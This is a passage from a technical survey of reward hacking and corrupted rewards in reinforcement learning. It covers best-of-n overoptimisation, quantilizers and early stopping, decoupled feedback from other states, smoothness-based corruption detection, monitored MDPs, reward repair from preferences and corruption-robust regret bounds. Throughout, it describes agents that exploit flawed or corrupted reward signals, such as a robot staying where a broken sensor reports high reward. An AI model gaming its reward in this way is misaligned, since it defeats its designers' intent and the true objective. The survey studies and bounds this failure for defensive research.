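
Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. Its root-mean-square error is then at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $n = 100$, the method returns a worthless response 1% of the time. With $n = 10{,}000$ it does so 63% of the time, and with $n = 100{,}000$ it almost always does.

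*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) restates a result from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) that the method's regret can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error, up to logarithmic factors. The reward model still scores the chosen response above an ordinary one in $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons. This win rate rises with $n$, so a developer who tracked nothing else could miss that the responses were getting worse.

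Huang and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every method that samples responses and scores them. It depends on coverage, $C = 1 + \chi^2$, where the divergence is between the policy used as the benchmark and the base model. If the benchmark always gives a response that the base model produces with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. With a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ under the base model, the worst-case regret against benchmarks with coverage up to $C$ is at least

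$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2} .$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 10{,}000$, this is 0.25. So even a very accurate reward model can't ensure that a method finds the best responses if the base model rarely produces them. Unlike Theorem 5.1, this result concerns regret against a specified benchmark, but the quality of the base policy again limits the possible guarantees.

Best-of-$n$ can match this limit only under a stricter notion of coverage and with a well-chosen $n$. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a method that accepts or rejects sampled responses to keep the chi-squared divergence small. Its regret is of the same order as the lower bound and doesn't eventually get worse as $n$ increases. On a set of school mathematics problems, increasing $n$ made the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rise and then fall, while that of their method did not fall.

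Jain and colleagues get a similar effect by adding random noise to the scores before picking the highest. They added the noise to protect the privacy of the people whose ratings trained the reward model, but the right amount also keeps regret within a constant factor of the lower bound if the reward model's errors are normally distributed and $n$ is large enough.

### Stopping early

An agent can also limit its optimisation by stopping before it reaches the highest observed reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied how true reward changes as an agent optimises a different, observed reward more strongly. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments on small artificial environments, true reward peaked and then fell. The experiments used randomly generated rewards, so the percentage is weak evidence of how common the problem is in real systems.

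Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point, its occupancy measure, and the set of all such points is a polytope. A reward function is a direction in that space, and maximising it moves the policy's point in that direction until it reaches the boundary. The point then has to move along the boundary, and each time it meets another face, its path turns further away from the direction of the observed reward.

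Suppose the directions of observed and true reward are at most 30° apart. A step within 60° of the observed direction is then within 90° of the true one, so it can't reduce true reward, but a step beyond 60° might. An agent that stops at that point avoids reducing true reward, whichever of the possible true rewards is correct. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early stopping method avoids such reductions and derive regret bounds for it. The method needs no base policy, but the designers have to know an upper limit on the angle, which is about as hard to establish as a correlation. If the limit is too large, the agent stops very early and gives up much of the available reward.

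### Does limited optimisation cost too much?

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety objects that limiting optimisation in this way reduces performance too much. The experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues give some idea of the loss. They compared each method's improvement over the base policy with the improvement from training on true reward. The occupancy penalty achieved 84% of that improvement in the traffic simulation and 86% in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the best of the other penalties achieved 21%. Carey's quantilizers did worse than plain imitation in two tasks out of three. The objection is therefore right for some tasks, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones.

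This problem is most serious when designers want an agent to do something that people almost never manage. If a person would find a certain plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer can choose it reliably only if its hidden cost is allowed to be up to about a million times the person's. For some of these tasks, however, the designers can check the result. A computer can verify a formal proof, so searching as hard as possible for one has little hidden cost. The difficult cases are those where good results are both rare and hard to recognise.

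In such cases, the lower bounds are a reason not to simply optimise harder. Under Taylor's assumption, a rule can get more observed reward than the quantilizer only by giving less protection, and Huang and colleagues' bound covers every method that samples and scores responses. Developers may have good reason to accept the extra risk if the alternative is an agent nobody uses, but they then have no guarantee.

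Designers can get more performance and keep the guarantee by raising the correlation $r$ or starting from a better base policy. With $r = 0.9$, the largest guaranteed gain in the earlier table is 0.59 standard deviations, and moving from the top fifth to the top hundredth removes the guarantee. Raising $r$ to 0.99 increases the largest guaranteed gain to 1.35 standard deviations. With a better base policy, the guaranteed gain starts from a higher level. Designers could also check an improved policy thoroughly and use it as the next base policy, provided they measure its hidden cost or correlation again, because the old values no longer apply.

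## Checking a state's reward against information from other states

In a CRMDP, the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is standing in the shower. If the sensor there is broken, no other evidence contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower gives any reward. With this feedback, they prove that average regret can fall to zero despite corruption.

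### Reports about other states

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives a report about a randomly chosen state $s'$, possibly $s$ itself. The report is a reward $\hat R_s(s')$, or a blank if the agent can't observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every report about another state is blank.

A state now counts as corrupt if the agent receives any false report there, whichever state the report is about. The earlier assumption of limited corruption now means that reports received in safe states are never false and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt.

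The paper's example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and assumes that at most one state is corrupt. The agent receives the same two reports in both states: state 1 has reward 0 and state 2 has reward 1. If either report were false, both states would be corrupt, which the assumption rules out, so the agent knows both true rewards. An ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and can rule out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards.

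| Agent | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| With decoupled feedback | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

This works only because the reports agree. Suppose the robot receives a report in the kitchen that the shower is worth 0, and a report in the shower that it is worth 1. One of the two places is corrupt, but the robot can't tell which. With a report from a third place, such as the hall, it could decide by majority vote.

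### How many observers it takes

Theorem 19 in the paper turns this into a general condition. The environment must be communicating, and each state $s'$ must meet at least one of two requirements:

- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

An agent that explores at random then learns every true reward in a finite expected number of steps. A report from a safe state is always true. Among more than $2q$ reports, at most $q$ are false, so at least $q + 1$ are true. The true reports all give the same value, so that value wins the vote.

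With exactly $2q$ observers, none of them safe, the vote can tie. If $q$ reports give 0 and the other $q$ give 1, either half could be corrupt. The agent would see the same history in both cases, as in the No Free Lunch proof.

The required number of observers depends on the number of corrupt states, not the total number of states. If two of a thousand states are corrupt, an agent with five observers for each state can identify every true reward. This works even if the agent can't stay in one state and high-reward states are rare.

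Everitt and colleagues mention that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent identified corrupt states as it went along. Once a vote shows that a state is corrupt, the agent can ignore all reports from it, and at most $q - 1$ corrupt states remain. But this doesn't help if the false reports from corrupt states are all about the one state where the vote is tied.

### From true rewards to low regret

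Theorem 20 states that, under the same conditions, the average regret of the true-reward agent tends to zero. Without decoupled feedback, this Bayesian agent had almost the largest possible regret.

The proof compares it with a simpler agent that works in two stages. The two-stage agent explores until it knows the true rewards, then runs UCRL2, the standard algorithm for problems without corruption, on those rewards. If exploration takes $N$ steps on average, its regret after $t$ steps is at most

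$$B(t) = N + c\,D\,|S|\sqrt{t\,|A|\log t} + \sqrt t .$$

The first term is the most the agent can lose while exploring, and the other two come from UCRL2. The total grows more slowly than $t$.

No agent has a lower expected regret under the prior $b$ than the true-reward agent, so its expected regret is also at most $B(t)$. Regret is never negative, so a single environment $\mu$ can't contribute more than the whole of this. It follows that

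$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi^{\mathrm{CR}}_{b,t}, s_0, t) \le \frac{B(t)}{b(\mu)} ,$$

and dividing by $t$ gives a bound that tends to zero.

The agent's bound still depends on its prior. If the agent gave the actual environment a probability of one in a million, its bound is a million times that of the two-stage agent. The worst-case bound also requires a smallest prior probability. An infinite class of environments has none, so the proof then covers each environment separately but not all at once. The two-stage agent has neither problem and is easier to compute.

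The paper bounds the exploration time by

$$N \le 4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3 .$$

The derivation starts with the time needed to reach a given state. The fastest policy takes at most $D$ steps on average, so it arrives within $2D$ steps at least half of the time. An agent that acts at random chooses the same $2D$ actions as this policy with probability $1/|A|^{2D}$. It therefore needs at most $2|A|^{2D}$ attempts on average, each of $2D$ steps, or $4D|A|^{2D}$ steps. Each visit gives the agent a report about a random state, so it needs $|S|$ visits on average to get a report about a particular one. Summing these times over all $|S|^2$ pairs of states gives the bound.

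The theorem proves that learning is possible, but its bound is large. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, it is about $2 \times 10^{10}$ steps, or more than 660 years at one step per second.

The random walk contributes a factor of about a million to this number. An agent that already knew how to get from any state to any other would need fewer than 2,000 steps. It would have to visit each state about 29 times on average to get information about all ten states, which makes about 290 visits, and each visit takes at most six steps on average, including the time to leave and come back.

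### Where the reports could come from

Everitt and colleagues use Theorem 19 to judge several ways of teaching an agent what to value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the theorem's condition fails if any risky state can be corrupt.

Inverse reinforcement learning does somewhat better. When a supervisor chooses one action over another, the agent learns about the states that those actions lead to. But those states are usually only a few steps away, so too few other states may provide information about any given state's reward. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes the cooperative version as a borderline case. In the paper's two-state counterexample, only the corrupt state provides any information about rewards.

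They are more optimistic about stories and human evaluation. A story can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear stories in many places, so having more than $2q$ observers is realistic. There may be a state where the agent hears only stories about its own greatness, but stories from elsewhere can outvote them. With human evaluation, a supervisor occasionally assesses a situation carefully. This can happen while the agent is back in the lab, which meets the requirement for a safe observer. They conclude that both approaches can solve the problem under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that combining several sources is probably safest.

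This conclusion applies to sensory corruption, where something garbles a correct report on its way to the agent. If the supervisor is wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in the lab, the kitchen and the hall. A thousand reports from one mistaken person count as only one independent report, and a large collection of stories may share a bias. The authors acknowledge such errors and suggest analysing them under different assumptions. Designers who rely on the theorem therefore need evidence that most of the observers won't make the same mistake, and this is much harder to get than a large number of observers.

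### Rewards that clash with their neighbours

An agent may not need reports if the rewards of nearby states already limit what a state can be worth. Mancuso and colleagues rely on this to detect what they call spiky corruption. With $d$ for the distance between states, their smoothness assumption is

$$|\dot R(x) - \dot R(y)| \le d(x, y) \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and } y .$$

They then measure how badly the observed reward of $x$ violates this rule against the states in a set $A$. One measure counts the violations. The other adds up their sizes:

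$$V_A(x) = \sum_{y \in A} \max\bigl\{0,\; |\hat R(x) - \hat R(y)| - d(x, y)\bigr\} .$$

The paper prints min where this formula has max. That must be a mistake, because with min every violation would count as zero and only the pairs that obey the rule would affect the total.

The second assumption is that corrupt states stand out from honest ones by this measure. It holds by a wide margin in the first test grid, where each step between tiles is a distance of 1. Each of the two corrupt corners has a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11, and violates the rule when compared with eight honest tiles, by a total of 17. No honest tile violates it when compared with more than two others, or by more than 4 in total.

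The detection algorithm therefore ranks the two corners first. After it marks one, the other still clashes with eight unmarked tiles, so the algorithm marks that one too. It then stops because no clashes remain.

The algorithm always finds exactly the corrupt states (Proposition 1). By the second assumption, the corrupt states all come before the honest ones in the ranking, and each still clashes with some honest state when the algorithm reaches it. Once the algorithm has marked them all, only honest states remain. Their observed rewards are their true rewards, which obey the rule, so it marks none of them.

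The agent can then use the honest states to limit the true reward of a corrupt state $x$:

$$\max_{y}\,\bigl[\dot R(y) - d(x,y)\bigr] \;\le\; \dot R(x) \;\le\; \min_{y}\,\bigl[\dot R(y) + d(x,y)\bigr] ,$$

where $y$ ranges over the honest states. For the corrupt corners, the limits are 6 and 7, so the agent knows their true reward to within 1 without any further information.

By Proposition 2, if an agent plans with the upper limits, its regret is at most the expected sum of the gaps between the upper and lower limits over the states it visits. This is because its expected total reward, computed from the upper limits, is at least the best policy's expected true total, and its own expected true total is lower than the computed one by at most the expected sum of these gaps. In the first test grid, the best route under the upper limits avoids both corners, so the bound is zero.

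Mancuso and colleagues admit that the bound is "not particularly useful as a theoretical result", because it is easy to construct environments where it is as large as the whole range of possible returns. For example, suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and every honest state near a corrupt one has a reward of 0 and is at a distance of 0.9 from it. The corrupt state's true reward could then be anything from 0 to 0.9, so an agent that stays there has a bound of at least 0.9 per step. They suggest that the limits have a more practical use when asking a supervisor about a state is expensive, because the agent can use them to choose the question that would reduce the bound most.

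Proposition 3 guarantees zero regret for an agent that plans with the lower limits. No policy's reward under these limits exceeds its true reward. If an optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, its reward under the limits equals its true reward.

The table gives the results for both grids. The rewards per episode were the same in each.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes needed, first grid | Episodes needed, second grid |
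|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on observed rewards | 73 | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
| Standard, trained on true rewards | 64 | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| With detection, trained on true rewards | 64 | 64 | 32,250 | 51,750 |
| With detection, trained on observed rewards | 64 | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |

These numbers fit episodes of eight steps. The standard agent crosses three tiles worth 6 each, reaches a corrupt corner and stays there, which gives an observed reward of $3 \times 6 + 5 \times 11 = 73$. The third row shows that detection does little harm when nothing is corrupt. Mancuso and colleagues think the last agent needed more episodes because good and bad routes differ less in reward once the agent corrects the corners, though they warn that the episode counts are noisy.

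In the second grid, the best route crosses a corrupt tile, so Proposition 3 doesn't apply. The agent still found that route because the neighbouring tiles determine the corrupt tile's true reward to be exactly 8. The paper's picture of the grid shows this reward as 6, but if it were 6, no route could earn 64, and a 6 next to a 9 would violate the smoothness assumption.

In these experiments, the algorithm checked one trajectory at a time instead of the whole grid, so corrupt states must stand out on every trajectory the agent might take. If a path has one uncorrupted tile and one corrupt tile, each conflicts equally with the other, and the agent cannot tell which is corrupt, just as with two conflicting reports.

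### When some rewards are never visible

Once an agent knows that a state is corrupt, it can discard the observed reward there and treat the true reward as missing. In the monitored MDPs of Kazemipour and colleagues, a monitor, such as a supervisor or a camera, determines whether the agent sees its true reward or nothing. The agent may have to press a button or accept a penalty to see it.

Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that anything unfamiliar is good until they find out otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that if rewards are sometimes unobservable, such an agent may settle for a poor policy without exploring enough to resolve its uncertainty. The paper proposes a different exploration strategy that converges to an optimal policy. But if a reward is *never* observable, an optimistic agent could keep trying to see it forever, so Kazemipour and colleagues assume the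 worst about unseen rewards. To keep this pessimism from discouraging exploration, their algorithm sets aside some episodes only for trying to see new rewards.

Their theorem compares the agent with the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. Let $p$ be the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward, $H$ the maximum length of an episode, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which determines how much less later rewards count. With high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of this benchmark at all but about

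$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3\,(1-\gamma)^5\,p}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The states and actions include those of the monitor. If rewards are visible 5% of the time, the bound is twenty times as large as when they are always visible. The authors prove for a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on $p$ is essentially unavoidable.

This was the first such bound for monitored MDPs, but like Theorem 19 it doesn't predict realistic learning times. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the experiments, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion. The algorithm outperformed an earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In one grid, certain tiles carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The agent learned to avoid them even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time.

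The benchmark policy has the highest guaranteed return, but another policy may have lower worst-case regret. Suppose an agent can choose between gold worth 0.1 and an option whose reward it never sees, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The pessimistic agent takes the gold and is sure of 0.1, but its regret could be 0.9. If it took the unseen option, its regret would be at most 0.1. An agent that spends 90% of its time on the unseen option and the rest on the gold has the lowest possible worst-case regret, 0.09. For designers who worry about harm, guaranteed return is usually the better criterion. If the unseen reward could be as low as −10, an agent that minimised worst-case regret would also take the gold about 92% of the time.

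### Rewards that only an experiment reveals

Some hidden rewards have no observable effects. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives an example with two actions, one of which always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. No mistake is irreversible, but all states look the same, so the agent can never learn which action is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, it loses an average of 0.5 per step compared with an agent that knows.

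A meaningful regret bound has to use the hidden reward itself rather than its expected value. Substituting the expected value leaves each policy's expected reward unchanged, but it hides a real loss of 0.5 per step in this example. The regret falls to zero because the benchmark policy must then also be chosen as if the better action were unknown.

Kosoy instead requires that rewards depend only on differences the agent could in principle detect, and that the reward of a random mixture of situations be the average of their rewards. If such a reward function also varies continuously, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward when it began. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see their colours but may not know which metal is heavier, so it can weigh them to find out. Other experiments do damage, such as opening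 a shutter to check on paperclips inside a box when opening it wrecks them.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for agents that can observe the state but may need experiments to estimate its reward. Average regret under the prior shrinks at least as fast as

$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

when $\gamma$ approaches 1, up to a factor that grows with the length of the experiments and the complexity of the possible reward functions. For rewards that the agent sees directly, the corresponding bound has a square root.

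A rough calculation for a run of $T$ steps gives the same cube root. If the agent uses $m$ steps for experiments, it loses up to $m$ units of reward. Its estimates are then off by about $1/\sqrt m$, so it loses about $T/\sqrt m$ over the rest of the run. The total loss is smallest when $m$ is about $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, the agent should use about 10,000 for experiments and will lose about 0.02 per step, compared with about 0.001 at the square-root rate.

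### Repairing a reward function with preferences

Designers can also use outside information to correct the reward function itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with the designers' imperfect reward and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat R_{\text{repaired}} = \hat R + g .$$

The method corrects the reward function using people's preferences between pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. In each round, one trajectory comes from a policy that maximises the current repaired reward, and the other from a reference policy. If people prefer the reference trajectory although its reward is lower, the reward function needs correcting. The method then favours lowering the reward of the trajectory people liked less over raising the reward of the one they preferred, because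 most known failures come from rewards that are too high.

Two small examples show when this works. In the first, the agent chooses among four end states. State 1 has the highest observed reward and state 4 the second highest, but state 4 has the highest true reward. The reference policy goes to state 3, which is truly better than state 1. One preference for state 3 over state 1 is enough to lower the reward of state 1, and the agent then goes to state 4. With $n$ end states, comparing random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average to get the same result.

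In the second example, the agent moves after the first correction to a state that is better than the reference state but not the best available. People prefer this state to the reference state, and that preference agrees with the current reward, so nothing changes. The agent stays there and loses reward in every later round.

A variant of the method avoids this by exploring deliberately. When necessary, it compares the two policies whose difference it is least certain about, among those that could still be optimal. Over $T$ rounds, its total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that:

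- the true return of a trajectory is a linear function of known features;
- people prefer one trajectory to another with a probability that depends only on the difference in true return, according to a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model;
- the designers know limits on the size of the features and their weights.

The second assumption matters most for corruption. It allows people to make random mistakes, which average out over many comparisons, but not systematic ones. If a faulty camera made dry tomatoes look watered, people would prefer the wrong trajectories and the bound would no longer hold. Like the guarantee for safe observers in Theorem 19, this one depends on an uncorrupted source of information.

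The bound can also be very loose, because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the returns. The constant grows this way because people almost always choose a trajectory that is much better than the alternative, so their choice gives little information about how much better it is. If returns range from −10 to 10, the constant is about 22,000. Even without the other constants, the bound then exceeds the largest possible regret for the first million rounds.

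Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave deliberate exploration out of their experiments because it is intractable in large environments, so the regret bound doesn't apply to those experiments. For the version without deliberate exploration, they prove a weaker guarantee that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that people's preferences are noise-free and reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour. The simulated preferences in the experiments were noisy and based on total reward, so they don't quite meet these conditions.

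The experiments used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and a harder version of the tomato gridworld. The method collected between 361 and 6,241 preferences per round, depending on the environment, and ended with a better policy than the reference in all four. It significantly outperformed every rival at some point in each environment except traffic, and no rival significantly outperformed it after the first round of preferences. The simulated preferences came from the true reward function, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people's judgments are also corrupt.

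The method also needs a reasonable initial reward function. It didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato gridworld when it started from a random one. In the glucose simulation, the true results eventually got worse when a new policy was trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. The preferences had corrected the errors that earlier policies exploited, but the new policy apparently exploited others after longer training.

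## Bounds when the total amount of corruption is limited

Human feedback can also go wrong in bursts, for instance when one careless annotator labels a batch of comparisons or a group of users posts fake ratings for a week. A large body of theory covers such cases by assuming an adversary who can change the rewards in any state, and often the transitions too, as long as the changes over the whole run total at most a budget $C$.

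In this literature, the agent usually plays $T$ rounds. Each round is an episode of $H$ steps, after which the agent returns to a starting state. $T$ and $C$ are numbers here, not the transition and corruption functions of the earlier sections.

### What the budget counts

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2025) gave the first guarantee of this kind for reinforcement learning with corrupted transitions. In that paper, $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes. Before each episode, the adversary sees the agent's policy, but not the outcome of the agent's random draws, and decides whether to corrupt the episode. If it does, it can choose any rewards and transitions.

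Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a finer measure. They scale rewards so that a round is worth at most 1 in total, and define the corruption in round $t$ as

$$c_t = H \max_{s,a}\,\max_{V}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[r + V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_t[r + V(s')]\,\bigr| , \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t .$$

Here $r$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $V$ is any function that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The first expectation is taken in the uncorrupted environment and the second in the environment in round $t$. If only rewards are corrupt, $V$ cancels and $c_t$ is $H$ times the largest error in any reward, which is at most 1. This budget counts corruption everywhere, including in states the agent never visits. Regret is measured in uncorrupted reward, which corresponds to true reward.

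*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary act after seeing the agent's action. Its $C$ is the number of corrupted steps, so it counts corruption only in the states and actions the agent visits.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares the two ways of counting corruption in bandits where an action's reward is a linear function of $d$ known features. $C$ adds up the errors on the chosen actions only, while $C_\infty$ adds up the largest error among all actions in each round. The best possible regret is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$ or $d\sqrt T + \sqrt d\,C_\infty$, whichever is smaller. Only an agent that randomises can achieve the second rate, because an adversary knows a deterministic agent's next action and can corrupt that one alone, which makes $C_\infty$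 equal to $C$.

### Widening the confidence intervals

Suppose that the agent knows $C$ and has tried an action $N$ times in some state. Noise alone gives its average reading an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. If the corruption in those readings adds up to at most $C$, it can shift the average by a further $C/N$. The agent therefore uses a confidence interval of width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}} + \frac{C}{N} ,$$

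up to constants, and then acts optimistically, as UCRL2 does. With $C = 1{,}000$, the second term is 0.1 after 10,000 tries and 0.01 after 100,000.

An optimistic agent loses roughly the width of the interval on each try. Over $N$ tries, the first term of the width adds up to about $2\sqrt{N \log T}$. The second, capped at 1 per try, adds up to about $C(1 + \ln(N/C))$. Summing over all state-action pairs gives regret of order $\sqrt{|S||A|T} + |S||A|C$, up to logarithmic factors. For a known $C$, Wu and colleagues prove a bound with one more term, $|S|^2|A|$, which doesn't grow with $T$ or $C$.

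The interval narrows only because $C$ stays fixed while $N$ grows. In the shower example, every new reading is as wrong as the last, so the corruption grows in proportion to $N$ and a valid interval would never narrow.

Widening the interval is not always enough. Wei and colleagues give an example of a linear model where the available actions are $-1$ and $1$ at first, and only $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ later. The adversary reverses the sign of the first $C$ rewards. Because those actions were large, it takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ correct readings from the small actions to outweigh them. Regret can then be of order $\sqrt{CT}$, or about 32,000 for $T = 10^6$ and $C = 1{,}000$, compared with 2,000 for a rate of $\sqrt T + C$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes a remedy from 2022 that weights each observation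 according to its uncertainty.

### Finding the budget by running several learners

Designers rarely know $C$. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020), which deals with a related learning problem, explains why an agent can't start with a low guess for $C$ and double it whenever the corruption exceeds the guess. The agent observes neither the corruption nor its own loss, so it can't tell when to double.

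Lykouris and colleagues instead run about $\log T$ learners in parallel. Learner $\ell$ gets the data from about a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the episodes. If 1,000 of a million episodes are corrupt, the tenth learner gets about one episode in a thousand, and on average only one of the corrupt ones. The adversary can't avoid this, because it doesn't know which learner will get each episode's data.

This learner is reliable but slow, so the algorithm uses it to limit the faster learners' choices. It rules out any action whose upper confidence limit is below another action's lower limit, and the faster learners choose from the remaining actions. The faster learners may reach states that the slow learner rarely visits, so the algorithm sometimes switches to a slower learner partway through an episode.

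Wei and colleagues let the learners compete:

1. Learner $i$ assumes that $C$ is at most $2^i$. The lowest guess is around $\sqrt T$, since less corruption than that doesn't change the rate.
2. In each round, the algorithm picks a learner at random, choosing each higher guess about half as often as the one below it. A learner that runs rarely also meets little of the corruption.
3. The algorithm scales up each learner's total reward to allow for how rarely it ran. If a learner with a low guess has done worse than one with a higher guess by more than chance and its own regret bound allow, the lowest guess must be too low.
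4. The algorithm drops the lowest guess and starts again with the rest.

The regret bound then grows by only logarithmic factors when $C$ is unknown. But the comparison in the third step uses observed rewards. If the observed reward in the shower is always 1, a learner that stays there gets the highest possible score, so the test does not reject it.

The table compares three algorithms that don't require $C$ as an input, including the one in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021). The last three columns give the bound on average regret per round for $T = 10^6$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps. "None" means the bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

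| Algorithm | Regret rate | $C = 100$ | $C = 1{,}000$ | $C = T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $(1 + C)\sqrt T + C^2$ | 0.11 | none | none |
| Chen and colleagues | $\sqrt T + C^2$ | 0.011 | none | none |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt T + C$ | 0.0011 | 0.002 | none |

With $C = 1{,}000$, restoring the omitted factors for the numbers of states and actions raises the last algorithm's 0.002 to about 0.006 for two states and two actions, and to 0.14 for a grid of 25 tiles with five actions.

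### Why regret must grow with the budget

Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a regret term linear in $C$. If an agent has ten actions and $C = 1{,}000$, the adversary can make the best action look worthless the first 1,000 times the agent tries it. An agent that tries every action 1,000 times spends 9,000 rounds on inferior ones. If it gives up on an action sooner, that action might be the best one, and the agent could lose reward in every remaining round. Regret is therefore at least of order $C|A|$ in a long enough run. They extend this to $C|S||A|$ for problems with many states, which matches their upper bound.

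Wu et al. also prove a limit for agents that don't know $C$. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T + T^{\alpha}C^{\beta}$ for every $T$ and $C$, then $\alpha + \beta/2$ must be at least 1. Wei et al.'s rate of $\sqrt T + C$, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, doesn't contradict this limit because the two papers count corruption differently. Wu's adversary sees the action first and uses up budget only on the readings it changes, whereas Wei's must commit before the agent's random draw. If $C$ is unknown and counts only corruption where the agent goes, a corruption term that doesn't grow with $T$ must be at least of order $C^2$.

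### Regret in corrupted reward

Some papers have bounds that hardly depend on reward corruption because they measure a different regret. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lets an adversary choose the losses (negative rewards) freely and limits only the corruption of transitions, $C^P$, which is the sum, over rounds and steps, of the largest change in any state-action pair's transition probabilities. Its algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T + C^P$, even if $C^P$ is unknown.

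However, Jin and colleagues compare policies by the losses that the adversary sets. By this measure, a robot that stands in the shower has no regret, because the false reading counts as its reward. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) uses the same measure and reaches the best possible rate for arbitrary losses and fixed transitions, $H\sqrt{|S||A|T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues explain that a bound on regret in the uncorrupted environment must also include the total corruption of the losses, $C^L$, giving $\sqrt T + C^P + C^L$.

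Bounds that grow more slowly than $C$ usually measure regret this way too. Even by this measure, regret can grow almost in proportion to $C$ on problems constructed in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026).

### Corrupted preferences and other recent results

Di and Gu keep true and observed reward separate. In their bandit problem, the true rewards change from round to round, and an adversary corrupts each observed reward after seeing the action. Standard algorithms for rewards that change divide each observed reward by the probability of the action. If an action had a probability of 1%, its observed reward is multiplied by 100, and the adversary can save its corruption budget for those rounds. Di and Gu limit the influence of each action directly. For $K$ actions and a known $C$, their regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$. Up to logarithmic factors, the first term matches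 the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound for the corruption term.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an agent that learns from $M$ sources, such as annotators or reward models. Each source compares the agent's behaviour with a reference in every episode. The probability that it prefers the agent's behaviour may differ from the ideal one, but over $K$ episodes the differences add up to at most $\omega$. The regret is then of order

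$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega ,$$

and no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. For $K = 10^6$ and $\omega = 100$, this is 1,100 with one source, 200 with a hundred and 110 with ten thousand. More annotators reduce the noise but not the shared error. An agent that treats the preferences as unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, which is 100,000 here.

If every annotator has a lasting preference for long answers that shifts each probability by 0.05, $\omega$ is 50,000. The bound then can't fall below 0.05 per episode, however many annotators there are.

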